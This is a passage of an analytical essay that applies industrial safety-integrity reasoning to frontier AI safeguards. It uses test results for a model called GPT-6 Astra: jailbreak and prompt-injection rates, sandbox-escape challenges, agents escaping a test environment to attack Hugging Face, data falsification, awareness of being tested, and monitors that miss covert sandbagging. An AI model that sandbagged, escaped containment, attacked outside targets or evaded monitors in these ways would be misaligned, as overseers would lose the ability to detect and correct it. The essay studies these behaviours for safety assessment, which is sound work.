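OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient without publishing a limit on how often they may fail. It did publish failure rates from its tests, and most of these convert to risk reduction factors between about 6 and 500. For some kinds of monitoring the factor is close to 1, which means almost no reduction. None of these factors amounts to a SIL, mainly because nobody knows how the test attacks compare with the ones the safeguards will face in use.

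### Refusals and hidden instructions

Most of the figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI ran many of the tests itself and summarised the results of others run by outside organisations.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. OpenAI used other AI models to write jailbreaks aimed at earlier GPT models, then tried them on Astra. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. OpenAI left out the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the released product, so the test measured only the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

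SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards that could also block an answer. Astra and its safeguards together stopped 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should stop, and let through 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had stopped 66.2% of the harmful requests and let through 99% of the harmless ones, so the improvement came with more blocking of legitimate users' requests.

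Other tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also gave the models ambiguous tasks in realistic office software and counted harmful outcomes the user had not intended, such as unauthorised payments.

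| Test | Tester | Failures, GPT-5.6 Sol | Failures, Astra | Astra's factor, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks, model alone | OpenAI | 41.0% | 8.5% | 12 |
| Severe biology jailbreaks, model alone | OpenAI | 89.7% | 1.8% | 56 |
| Harmful biology requests, with safeguards | SecureBio | 33.8% | 17.1% | 6 |
| Prompt injection, 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% | 12 |
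| Prompt injection, per attempt | OpenAI | 3.77% | 0.21% | 480 |
| Unintended harm in office tasks | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% | 33 |

The two biology tests gave Astra factors of 56 and 6. The lower factor came from SecureBio's test, which had more safeguards switched on, so the difference must be due to the requests it used and how it scored the answers. Readers can therefore learn little about a safeguard from a single percentage without a description of the test.

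### Converting the refusal rate

If Astra refuses 91.5% of harmful requests, 8.5% get through. The risk reduction factor is 1 / 0.085, or about 12, which is at the bottom of the SIL 1 band. GPT-5.6 Sol lets 41% through, so its factor is 1 / 0.41, or about 2.4, which is too low for any SIL.

OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra's refusal rate, which corresponds to risk reduction factors of 8.6 to 18. Sampling error alone therefore makes it doubtful that the result falls in the SIL 1 range. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is much clearer, since almost five times as many of the same jailbreaks succeeded against Sol.

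An attacker can also try again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. (It is a coincidence that GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate is also 59%.) Real attempts are not independent, and the error could go either way. If Astra always refused the same 91.5% of prompts and always answered the rest, an attacker who repeated one prompt ten times would gain nothing. An attacker who learned something from each refusal might do better than 59%.

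Both figures also depend on how OpenAI chose the prompts. The attacker models wrote them to beat earlier GPT models, so the prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, and this partly explains GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. But OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often than those in the test.

The factor of 12 is too pessimistic for the product as a whole because the test left out the other safeguards. A request that gets past Astra's refusals must still get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may restrict or ban the account that sent it.

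A failure to refuse may not lead to an accident. OpenAI thinks that somebody trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one bad answer would rarely be enough. A user can also combine individually permissible requests into a harmful project. OpenAI includes this in its description of the cyber threat, but a test that counts refusals of forbidden requests would miss it.

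The SIL 1 reading also uses the wrong column of IEC's table, the one for functions that are rarely needed. A popular AI model probably receives harmful requests all the time. If one arrived every hour and 8.5% got through, the safeguard would fail 0.085 times an hour, which is 8,500 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. Not every failure would be dangerous, but for the safeguard to qualify, no more than about one in 8,500 could be.

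### What one failure in 10,000 would take

Under the test-time formula for SILs, a developer needs about 30,000 representative attempts without a failure (3.0 / 0.0001) to claim at most one failure in 10,000 attempts with 95% confidence. A single failure would raise the number of attempts needed to about 47,000. At Astra's failure rate of 8.5%, the first failure would come after about a dozen attempts on average.

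Automated attackers make tests of this size practical, and OpenAI has already run a test more than half as large. It tested dots, a product launched in late September in which Astra works continuously as a personal agent and reads its user's email. OpenAI simulated 100 runs of 500 emails each, and an attacker model wrote 166 of the emails in each run. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded.

If those emails were independent and representative, the result would support a failure rate below about one in 5,500 at 95% confidence, which is in the SIL 3 band. But a single attacker model wrote all the attacks, and 166 of them went to the same agent in the same run. If only the 100 runs count as independent, the result supports a failure rate below about one in 33, which is SIL 1. The right number is probably between these two, but the test can't determine where.

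In a second test, the attacker model could revise each email after seeing how the agent responded to the last one. All 2,638 attempts failed, which supports a risk reduction factor of about 880 on the same generous assumptions.

Human testers did find weaknesses, however, so the result of zero successes in 16,600 attempts applies only to one automated attacker. OpenAI changed the agent's rules on when to ask for confirmation, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It released dots while still working on known vulnerabilities, because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce. This decision seems defensible.

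### Why representative attacks are hard to find

Engineers call a test representative if each kind of demand occurs about as often in the test as in service. They can achieve this for a pressure vessel because nobody is searching for the conditions under which its valve sticks.

Attackers deliberately search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Suppose that one prompt in a million gets past all of them. A tester who draws 30,000 prompts at random has a 97% chance of seeing no failures, and could then claim a failure rate below one in 10,000. That claim would be true of random prompts, but an attacker who found a working prompt could reuse it and share it, and the safeguards would fail nearly every time for anyone using it.

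OpenAI accepts that any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests, and it tries to make them hard to find. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched for them automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. For Astra, it reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the search, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. A thousand chips could complete 200,000 hours of work in a little over eight days.

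The searches on Astra found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures and continued testing. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks did not lead to a working exploit when all the safeguards were on. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

The effort needed to find a way around these safeguards seems a better measure of them than a refusal rate. People rate safes similarly, by how long they resist a burglar with tools. The figures still need careful interpretation, because OpenAI's testers could see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which made their search easier than an outsider's. But outsiders may have ideas that nobody at OpenAI tried. Every countermeasure also changes the system, so earlier failure-free tests do not fully apply to the new version.

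Test results can also be unrepresentative if the model behaves differently when a task looks like a test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI placed off-limits targets next to very difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits targets in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

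A different simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, showed that the warning was justified. In it, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. The clearer instruction therefore reduced the failures by a factor of 30, as much as many of the safeguards in the table. AISI adds that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and that it is unclear how much this influenced its actions.

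Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the two reasoning settings for which Apollo gives figures, Astra mentioned in 41% and 51% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

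OpenAI came closest to a representative sample when it replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff's ordinary work. Astra received 34 serious flags, about one in 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When asked to pick the genuine record, a judge model chose the simulated one 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. OpenAI says the results are more useful for estimating risk inside the company than for customers. The sample also contains no attackers, so it covers harm from the model overreaching but not misuse.

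### How fast monitors raise the alarm

According to Business Today, OpenAI's internal monitoring has several stages. Probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, other models review its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents can read the whole record to decide whether a person should step in.

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment. In the original incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point, so staff would have had plenty of time to stop them.

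This is encouraging, but it is one incident, and OpenAI had studied it before finishing the system. A replay also can't show whether staff would have acted on the alert.

The September breach also tested this. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. Detection took only a small part of the total time, and people spent the rest deciding what to do and doing it.

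Control Room, the stop system that OpenAI introduced in November, sets a time limit of 35 seconds for the last step only. Raj explains that the delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. CIOL adds that the underlying research program may keep running after a stop, although it can get no more output from the model. OpenAI has not published how many stops were false alarms, which matters because staff who see many false alarms may hesitate over a real one.

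Whether an alert within 15 or 30 minutes is fast enough depends on the harm. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra needed 29 hours for its first working browser attack and up to 12 hours for the one on an operating system, so a monitor could have many chances to interrupt such work. Sending a stolen file to the wrong place might take seconds, and the alert could come too late to stop it.

When customers use Astra, the monitoring runs alongside the agent without delaying each action, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitoring intervenes. For some requests from software developers, the system can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the work.

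### What monitors miss

Monitors catch some kinds of misbehaviour much more reliably than others. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor with access to the full record caught every successful attack. In tests of hidden sabotage, a similar monitor caught almost everything, though Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that would page the security team.

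The results were far worse for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first stage of the production monitor, which read the full record, caught almost none from either model.

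On a coding benchmark, that first stage caught 2.1% of the cases in which Astra was trying to avoid detection. A monitor that misses the other 97.9% has a risk reduction factor of 1.02. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. Astra did this only when instructed to, so the test measured its ability to do it rather than its tendency to. But capability tiers rely on tests, so a model that sandbagged undetected could be placed in too low a tier.

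### Containment against a stronger model

OpenAI tested containment by giving models 22 challenges based on software like that used in its own isolated environments. Astra broke through 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol one.

Taken literally, these results give the same software a risk reduction factor of 22 against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.2 against Astra. They are not the odds of an escape, because OpenAI built the test to find weak components and has further barriers behind them, including hardened virtual machines. Unlike a pressure vessel's relief valve, a sandbox can lose most of its value because what it contains has become more capable, even if the sandbox itself hasn't changed. A developer would therefore have to measure its risk reduction factor again for each more capable model.

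A safeguard also has to be switched on. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the agents were working in an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards. Process engineers face the same problem when somebody bypasses a trip for maintenance. If a safeguard is off for 1% of the demands on it, its risk reduction factor cannot exceed 100, even if it works perfectly the rest of the time.

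### Whether the layers fail together

OpenAI relies on several layers of safeguards, so their combined risk reduction matters more than that of any single layer. To guard against misuse, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject. If it is, a second model trained on OpenAI's safety policies determines whether to block the response.

Suppose these classifiers miss 5% of harmful requests overall, a figure invented for this example. If their failures were independent of Astra's, both layers would fail on 0.085 × 0.05 of jailbreaks, or 0.43%, and the combined factor would be about 235. But if the classifiers missed half of the jailbreaks that Astra failed to refuse, both would fail on 4.3%, and the factor would be only about 24. An assessor would therefore need to measure the second layer on attacks that got past the first.

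OpenAI's results for office tasks provide a small piece of evidence that the risk reductions from two safeguards, here training and a written policy, don't always multiply. The policy, which tells agents when to ask the user for confirmation, cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended harm from 18.8% to 8.0%, a factor of 2.35, but cut Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The same factor would have brought Astra's rate down to about 1.4%. Most likely, Astra's better training already prevented many of the mistakes the policy was meant to catch.

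Layers built from related AI models have further reasons to fail together. The Insider describes the monitor for OpenAI's training runs as another model, and OpenAI often uses one GPT model to judge another. Models from one company may share training data and blind spots. The refusals and the blocking model also depend on the same OpenAI policies about what is harmful. If those policies omit a dangerous kind of request, both layers will let it through, just as two trips set to the same wrong pressure would both open too late.

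For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible, and classifiers that read a model's internal activity may catch things that checks of its answers would miss. But separate training does not show that the safeguards fail independently. Programmers who worked separately in Knight and Leveson's experiment still wrote versions of a program that failed on the same inputs.

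OpenAI relaxes Astra's cyber restrictions for approved defenders, who need to create proof-of-concept exploits to find out which flaws are serious. Their requests for these exploits succeed 92% of the time, instead of 2.4%. OpenAI keeps some blocks and monitoring in place for them and requires extra account security. But an intruder who got into one of these accounts would face two weakened layers of protection at once, because both refusals and blocking are looser there.

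Monitoring also depends on the monitored model, because much of the evidence is the model's written reasoning. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Monitors have less evidence to read as models need to write less of their reasoning. The same progress can therefore increase the hazard and weaken the safeguard, so a calculation that multiplies the two as if they were independent can understate the risk.

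### From test results to a safety case

Engineers in other industries bring this kind of evidence together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because Astra's results differ so much between a chat, an office task and a hacking exercise.

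OpenAI has described safety cases with the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration, and the evidence so far does not support a stronger claim. Of the two assumptions in the September run's safety case, only the one about detection held. One detected breach and one successful replay are far too few to estimate the monitors' failure rate.

A developer could still make numerical claims about the parts of the system that do not have to recognise an attack. Control Room, for example, only has to carry out an order to stop. About 3,000 successful trial stops in a row would support a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and at 35 seconds each, the trials would take just over a day. The claim would hold only while no model was attacking Control Room itself, and it would not cover the monitor or the person who gives the order.

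## Does the SIL 4 argument carry over to general-purpose models?

When a plant needs more risk reduction than anyone can demonstrate, engineers have to change the plant. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would have to change a sufficiently dangerous model or restrict its use. The argument carries over to general-purpose models as a rule about evidence, that a safeguard counts only as far as someone has shown that it works. It doesn't give a fixed number for these models, because nobody knows how often an unprotected model would cause a catastrophe, and official limits on catastrophes can differ by a factor of 100,000.

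### The argument

Let *H* be the number of times a year that a model without safeguards would cause a given catastrophe, and let *T* be the number of times a year that society would tolerate it. The safeguards together need a risk reduction factor of

*R* = *H* / *T*

The argument for a ceiling has three premises.

1. *R* rises with capability, because a more capable model can cause a given harm more often (which raises *H*) or cause worse harm (which lowers *T*).
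2. *R* rises far enough to exceed what anyone can demonstrate.
3. The risk reduction that anyone can demonstrate has a maximum, *M*, which does not rise with capability.

If all three are true, *R* is greater than *M* above some level of capability. A developer could still write a stricter standard, such as a failure rate of one in a trillion, but nobody could show that the safeguards met it. The developer would instead have to lower *H* or make the harm less severe, by changing the model or what people can do with it.

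The second premise is easy to overlook. Once a model gives a would-be attacker all the help they can use, more capability does not raise *H* for that kind of attack, and *R* could level off below *M*.

But *R* can be hard to achieve even when it is not enormous. Suppose that an unprotected model would lead to one attack every ten years, each killing 1,000 people, and that society would tolerate one such attack every 100,000 years. *R* would be 0.1 / 0.00001, or 10,000, whereas most of the published tests of Astra's safeguards gave factors between about 6 and 500. The argument therefore does not depend on human extinction, although it seems strongest in that case.

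### How often society would tolerate a catastrophe

The figure of once in 100,000 years extends a British limit. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works next to a housing estate.

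The simplest way to extend the limit is inverse proportion, so that an accident with twice as many deaths may happen half as often. For *N* deaths, this gives

*T* = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / *N*) = 0.01 / *N*

For 1,000 deaths, *T* is one in 100,000 a year. For the deaths of all eight billion people, it is 1.25 in a trillion a year, or one extinction in 800 billion years, which is nearly 60 times the age of the universe.

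HSE itself used inverse proportion in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, which advised inspectors of major-hazard sites and put the 50-death limit on a line with this slope. But the guidance covered accidents at chemical sites, whereas the extinction figure extends the limit to an event with 160 million times as many deaths. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE derived it from one group of installations, at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable.

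Regulators also choose the slope, and some make the tolerable frequency fall faster than the number of deaths rises, because they consider one accident with 1,000 deaths worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. According to the HSE guidance, researchers had questioned building this aversion into a formula. If the tolerable frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be about 8 in a billion trillion a year.

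HSE regards a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable for an individual. If extinction had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, everyone would face that risk. Extinction would then be broadly acceptable by the individual measure, even though it would be 800,000 times too frequent by the extended societal one. HSE would not use the individual measure alone here, since it says that concerns about society as a whole often matter far more.

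Regulators disagree about much smaller disasters too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. A British body considered a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss body set that limit at 10⁻⁹ a year for fixed installations and tunnels.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose that an unprotected model had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction each year.

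| Basis for the limit on extinction | Tolerable frequency per year | Risk reduction factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's broadly acceptable individual risk | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| HSE's 50-death limit, inverse proportion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 80 million |
| Swiss 1,000-death limit, inverse proportion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 800 billion |
| HSE's 50-death limit, inverse square | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | About 10¹⁶ |

No one can demonstrate that AI safeguards come close to meeting any of the societal limits, so the argument does not depend on the exact figure of 1.25 in a trillion. People are most likely to disagree with its assumption that extinction can be treated as a much larger version of an industrial accident. Someone who cares about future generations might think even the strictest limit is too loose.

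Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that existential risk might call for a failure rate such as 10⁻¹², though they call all such figures speculative. The similarity to the extended HSE figure is a coincidence. They compare their rate with the aviation requirement of one failure in a billion hours, so it is presumably also hourly. That would be about 10⁻⁸ a year, over 8,000 times looser than the extended HSE figure.

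HSE also says that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. For anyone who counts extinction among them, *T* is zero and no finite risk reduction is enough. The argument is then too broad, because it would rule out any activity with the slightest chance of ending humanity, however weak the model involved.

### Whether more capable models need more protection

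*H* depends only partly on a model's abilities. Koessler and colleagues also mention the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them, and if they do so before attackers exploit the flaws, *H* could fall as capability rises.

The choice of baseline also matters. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase in risk that AI causes. They find it unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, each time a rival releases a similar model, a company's *H* and the protection it needs both fall, although nobody is safer. They warn that if companies also counted models they expected from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

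*T* may rise with capability too. Koessler and colleagues think a regulator can justify a looser limit for a technology with greater benefits, and AI's benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry. The maritime industry estimates benefits from company revenue, but revenue could leave out much of the value of a fundamental scientific advance.

The first premise is therefore a plausible trend with exceptions. It seems most likely to hold for harm that a model causes on its own initiative, because the supply of human attackers does not limit that harm. For misuse, a developer would have to examine each kind of attack separately.

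### Whether demonstrable protection has a maximum

OpenAI's plans contain the main reply to the third premise. OpenAI expects its models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models, and says this will let its safeguards scale with capability. If so, *M* is not a fixed number, and a more capable model might never reach a ceiling.

But the same progress makes the hazard better at defeating its safeguards. Astra, for example, broke through many more of OpenAI's containment challenges than its predecessor did. Guards might improve as fast as the models they guard, but they need to improve faster. Suppose a guard only keeps pace with its model, so that it still misses one dangerous attempt in 100 and its risk reduction factor stays at 100. If the model meanwhile becomes able to cause disasters with 100 times as many deaths, the tolerable frequency, which is inversely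 proportional to deaths, becomes 100 times lower, and *R* rises a hundredfold.

The defender still has some advantages. A developer can inspect a model's internal activity, control its access to the internet, test it many thousands of times before release, and use more computing power for monitoring. But nobody has shown that these advantages grow as models become more capable.

OpenAI seems to recognise this kind of limit. It writes that the monitors that watch Astra for unauthorised actions "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase". Better alignment lowers *H* by changing the model, which is the approach the ceiling argument supports.

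Even an excellent guard needs evidence that it is reliable. If the guard is an AI model and another model checks it, that model needs evidence too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept chains like this, in which AI guards have simpler or different guards of their own, but they want the chain to end in conventionally engineered parts that people can verify. This would limit what models could contribute to their own defence, though they might still help people design and check the conventional parts.

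Engineers can sometimes demonstrate higher reliability than testing alone would support. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a Bayesian method for doing this when engineers thoroughly understand a system's design. If the engineers are 95% confident that the system has no faults, *n* hours of testing without a failure make it likely that the system will run for another 10*n* hours without one.

They combine this with "bootstrapping." A critical system may need to run without failure for a billion hours over the life of a fleet, but the few copies in service in the first year might run for only 100,000 hours. Engineers can therefore begin with 10,000 hours of tests and use each year of safe operation as evidence for the next.

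Frontier models are poor candidates for this approach. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand machine learning systems well enough to reach the initial 95% confidence. Bootstrapping also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which they say could be undermined by changes such as software updates and security exposure. OpenAI had planned to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra about a month after the original, leaving little time for either version to build up an operating record. If the risk is existential, there would also be no chance to learn from the first failure.

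The third premise is therefore defensible as a description of the present. There is a limit to how much protection developers can demonstrate today. That limit may rise, but nobody has good evidence that it will rise as fast as the need for protection.

### Where the comparison with industry is weakest

IEC's limit applies to one electronic system, not to all the layers together, so it does not supply a value for *M*. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives an example from the car industry, which has its own integrity levels from A to D. Designers can meet level D, the strictest, with two redundant and independent components at level B.

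The total is limited by how independent the layers are. If a single cause defeats every layer on one demand in a million, the combined factor can't exceed a million, however many layers there are. To demonstrate the factor of 80 million in the table, a developer would have to show that such causes arise on fewer than one demand in 80 million. That would be very hard for AI safeguards, which may share training data, policies and blind spots. A total ceiling for AI is therefore quite plausible, but the case for it rests on evidence about shared failures, not on the number in IEC's standard.

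An engineer also begins with a list of hazardous events, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list them all. Koessler and colleagues discuss the objection that AI is like electricity, so its developers cannot foresee or be responsible for everything people do with it. They think the concern is valid but that regulators can address it by specifying which effects count, much as courts do when causation alone does not make someone liable. For example, a limit might cover only large disasters that result from single events and for which no downstream company can be held accountable.

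The number of events on the list affects the limit for each. American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. An assessor could divide an annual limit of one in 100,000 for AI disasters equally among ten known routes, leaving one in a million for each. But an eleventh route that nobody had thought of would have no allowance and probably no safeguard.

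The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has proposed assessing AI systems within an operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars. The domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in dry weather. An assessor can ask how often the system fails under those conditions. A general-purpose model has no such domain unless its developer or user imposes one, so Khlaaf's proposal implies that somebody has to restrict the model's use before anyone can calculate its risk.

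Dividing *H* by *T* assumes that the safeguards do not affect the number of dangerous demands. This is roughly true of a pressure vessel, because pressure does not rise more often when the valve is stuck. But once people learn that a jailbreak works, more attackers may try it, so a failed safeguard can also increase the number of demands.

The most serious gap is that nobody can estimate *H* well. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from and that researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points, so neither has all the information. The ceiling argument may show that some level of capability is dangerous, but a developer can't use it to determine whether its latest model has reached that level.

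For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state how much risk they would accept, use that to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds. A limit set in advance is harder to relax later, but it would also give the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate, so a regulator would have to check the calculation.

### Attempts to give AI an integrity level

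Engineers who have tried to connect the two fields have mostly asked whether AI can perform a safety function, rather than how to protect people from AI. Their work is still relevant because many safeguards for frontier models, including classifiers and monitors, are themselves AI systems.

Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that whether an AI system needs a SIL depends on its task. Engineers treat a control system as a black box and set its SIL by considering what happens if it fails, so the SIL doesn't depend on whether the system uses ordinary code or a neural network. A nursing robot that gives out medicine would need a SIL, but an assistance system that a human could always override normally would not.

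Engineers treat failures of ordinary software as design mistakes, but Braband and Schäbe regard machine learning as a statistical model that will sometimes be wrong even when nobody has made a mistake. They would therefore give the AI part of the allowance for random dangerous failures. If a function is allowed one dangerous failure in a million hours, half of that rate might go to the AI and the rest to sensors and other hardware.

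This requires an error rate that assessors can trust. Braband and Schäbe want either perfect classification of the training data or a reliable way to calculate the probability of error, with data that represent the conditions of use. They also consider using an operating record instead, for which they quote 3 million hours without failure for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. At 95% confidence, the second figure supports only the least strict failure rate that SIL 4 allows. They conclude that assessors must analyse the model itself because such records are hard to accumulate.

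*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how far AI accuracy falls short of SIL requirements on railways. Developers typically aim for 80–99% accuracy in AI models. If a model with 99% accuracy made one decision a second, it would make 36 errors an hour. Even if only one in a million of those errors were dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors would still be more than three times the maximum SIL 1 allows.

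*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that IEC 61508's software tables do not recommend AI in protective systems at SIL 2 or above, because it can make a design harder to understand, predict and test. The restriction may not cover AI that performs the control task itself. Braband and Schäbe point out that the table entry concerns AI for correcting faults in a control system, and they consider control a different case.

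One option is to write new tables of development methods for AI, with stricter methods at higher SILs. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) concludes that these methods would have to be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for ordinary software at the same SIL, and expresses doubt that AI can meet such claims in practice. Simon Diemert and colleagues have proposed a similar scheme, in which the SIL of a function, the complexity of the AI component's inputs and the unpredictability of its outputs together determine how rigorous the development must be. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text and can answer the same question in many ways, so it would presumably need the most rigorous treatment. The scheme would still depend on development methods that nobody has invented.

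The closest equivalent to a tier without adequate safeguards comes from the international standards bodies. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) is a draft of a technical report, TR 5469, which they published in January 2024. The report divides AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
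- **Class II:** the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that give the technology the properties it needs.
- **Class III:** the existing standards are not enough, and engineers can't identify suitable other methods either.

The report also distinguishes between ways of using the technology, such as inside a safety function or only as a tool for designing one. Class III resembles the letter "b" in IEC's risk graph, because both mean that the available methods are inadequate. However, "b" applies when the hazard requires too much risk reduction, while Class III applies when nobody can justify relying on the technology, so the same neural network could be in Class III whether it controlled a reactor or a toy.

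In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, objected that the classes in an earlier draft depended on compliance with standards and not on features of the technology, and that the levels of use ignored the actual risk of the application. The first objection is sound if the classes are supposed to describe AI. But a class that changes when better methods appear is useful as a record of what engineers can currently justify, and it is closer to a rule about evidence than to a ceiling on danger.

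### Credit only for proven protection

Bloomfield and Rushby express the same idea in terms of credit. An assessor who takes what they call a pure dependability perspective gives no credit to AI components and relies on other parts of the system to keep it safe. At the opposite extreme, an assessor gives full credit to carefully trained and tested AI components. Most real designs are between the two.

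For a frontier model, the rule would be to credit each safeguard only with the risk reduction that the evidence supports, which is a factor of 1 if there is no evidence. Suppose a developer claims a factor of 100 each for refusals, classifiers and monitoring, or a million in total. An assessor finds good evidence for a factor of 10 for refusals and a factor of 5 for the classifiers, measured on attacks that got past the refusals. There is no evidence yet that the monitors can catch a model trying to evade them, so they get a factor of 1 and the credited total is 50.

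If an unprotected model would cause an attack that kills 1,000 people once every ten years, the developer would claim to have reduced the rate to once in ten million years. The assessor would accept only a reduction to once in 500 years, which is 200 times the extended HSE limit. The developer could then look for better evidence, add another layer of protection or change the model.

Parts of industry already limit how much reliability designers can assume, without implying that better performance is impossible. The 2003 process standard did this for ordinary control systems, and British nuclear inspectors did it for software.

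This version of the argument does not need the third premise. If models take over security work and produce safeguards that people can verify, developers get more credit for those safeguards and the practical ceiling rises. The rule also applies to *H*, so a developer would get no credit for an unsupported claim that few people would attempt an attack.

A critic could reply that an unproven safeguard can still be useful, and that a strict rule would delay valuable models because their protection was new. Such delay is a real loss, so the rule's strictness should depend on what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing with new technology where society can recover from failures, but not where the harm is existential or irreversible. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, says there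 are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice in AI. It recommends precaution where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe.

Under the rule, assessors still have to judge how dangerous an unprotected model would be. An assessor who gives the safeguards a factor of 50 has to decide whether that is enough, and two assessors could disagree about *H* by more than a factor of 50. But they could at least agree on how much protection the developer had demonstrated. A numerical ceiling would require them to agree on *H*, *T* and the best protection anyone could ever demonstrate, and the evidence does not settle any of the three.

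## What would reducing the hazard itself mean for an AI model?

A developer whose proven safeguards fall short of the limit by a factor of 200, as in the last example, could change the model instead of adding safeguards. Kletz advised keeping less of a dangerous material or using a milder one. Similarly, the developer could remove dangerous knowledge, build a different kind of system, or train a smaller model. It could also limit what the model can reach and who can use it.

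Suppose a thief copies the model's weights and runs them with every filter and monitor switched off. Any of these measures that makes the stolen copy less dangerous reduces the hazard, and the rest only guard against it. By this test, removing knowledge from the training data reduces the hazard and restricting access does not, although restricting access may prevent more harm in practice.

### Filtering the training data

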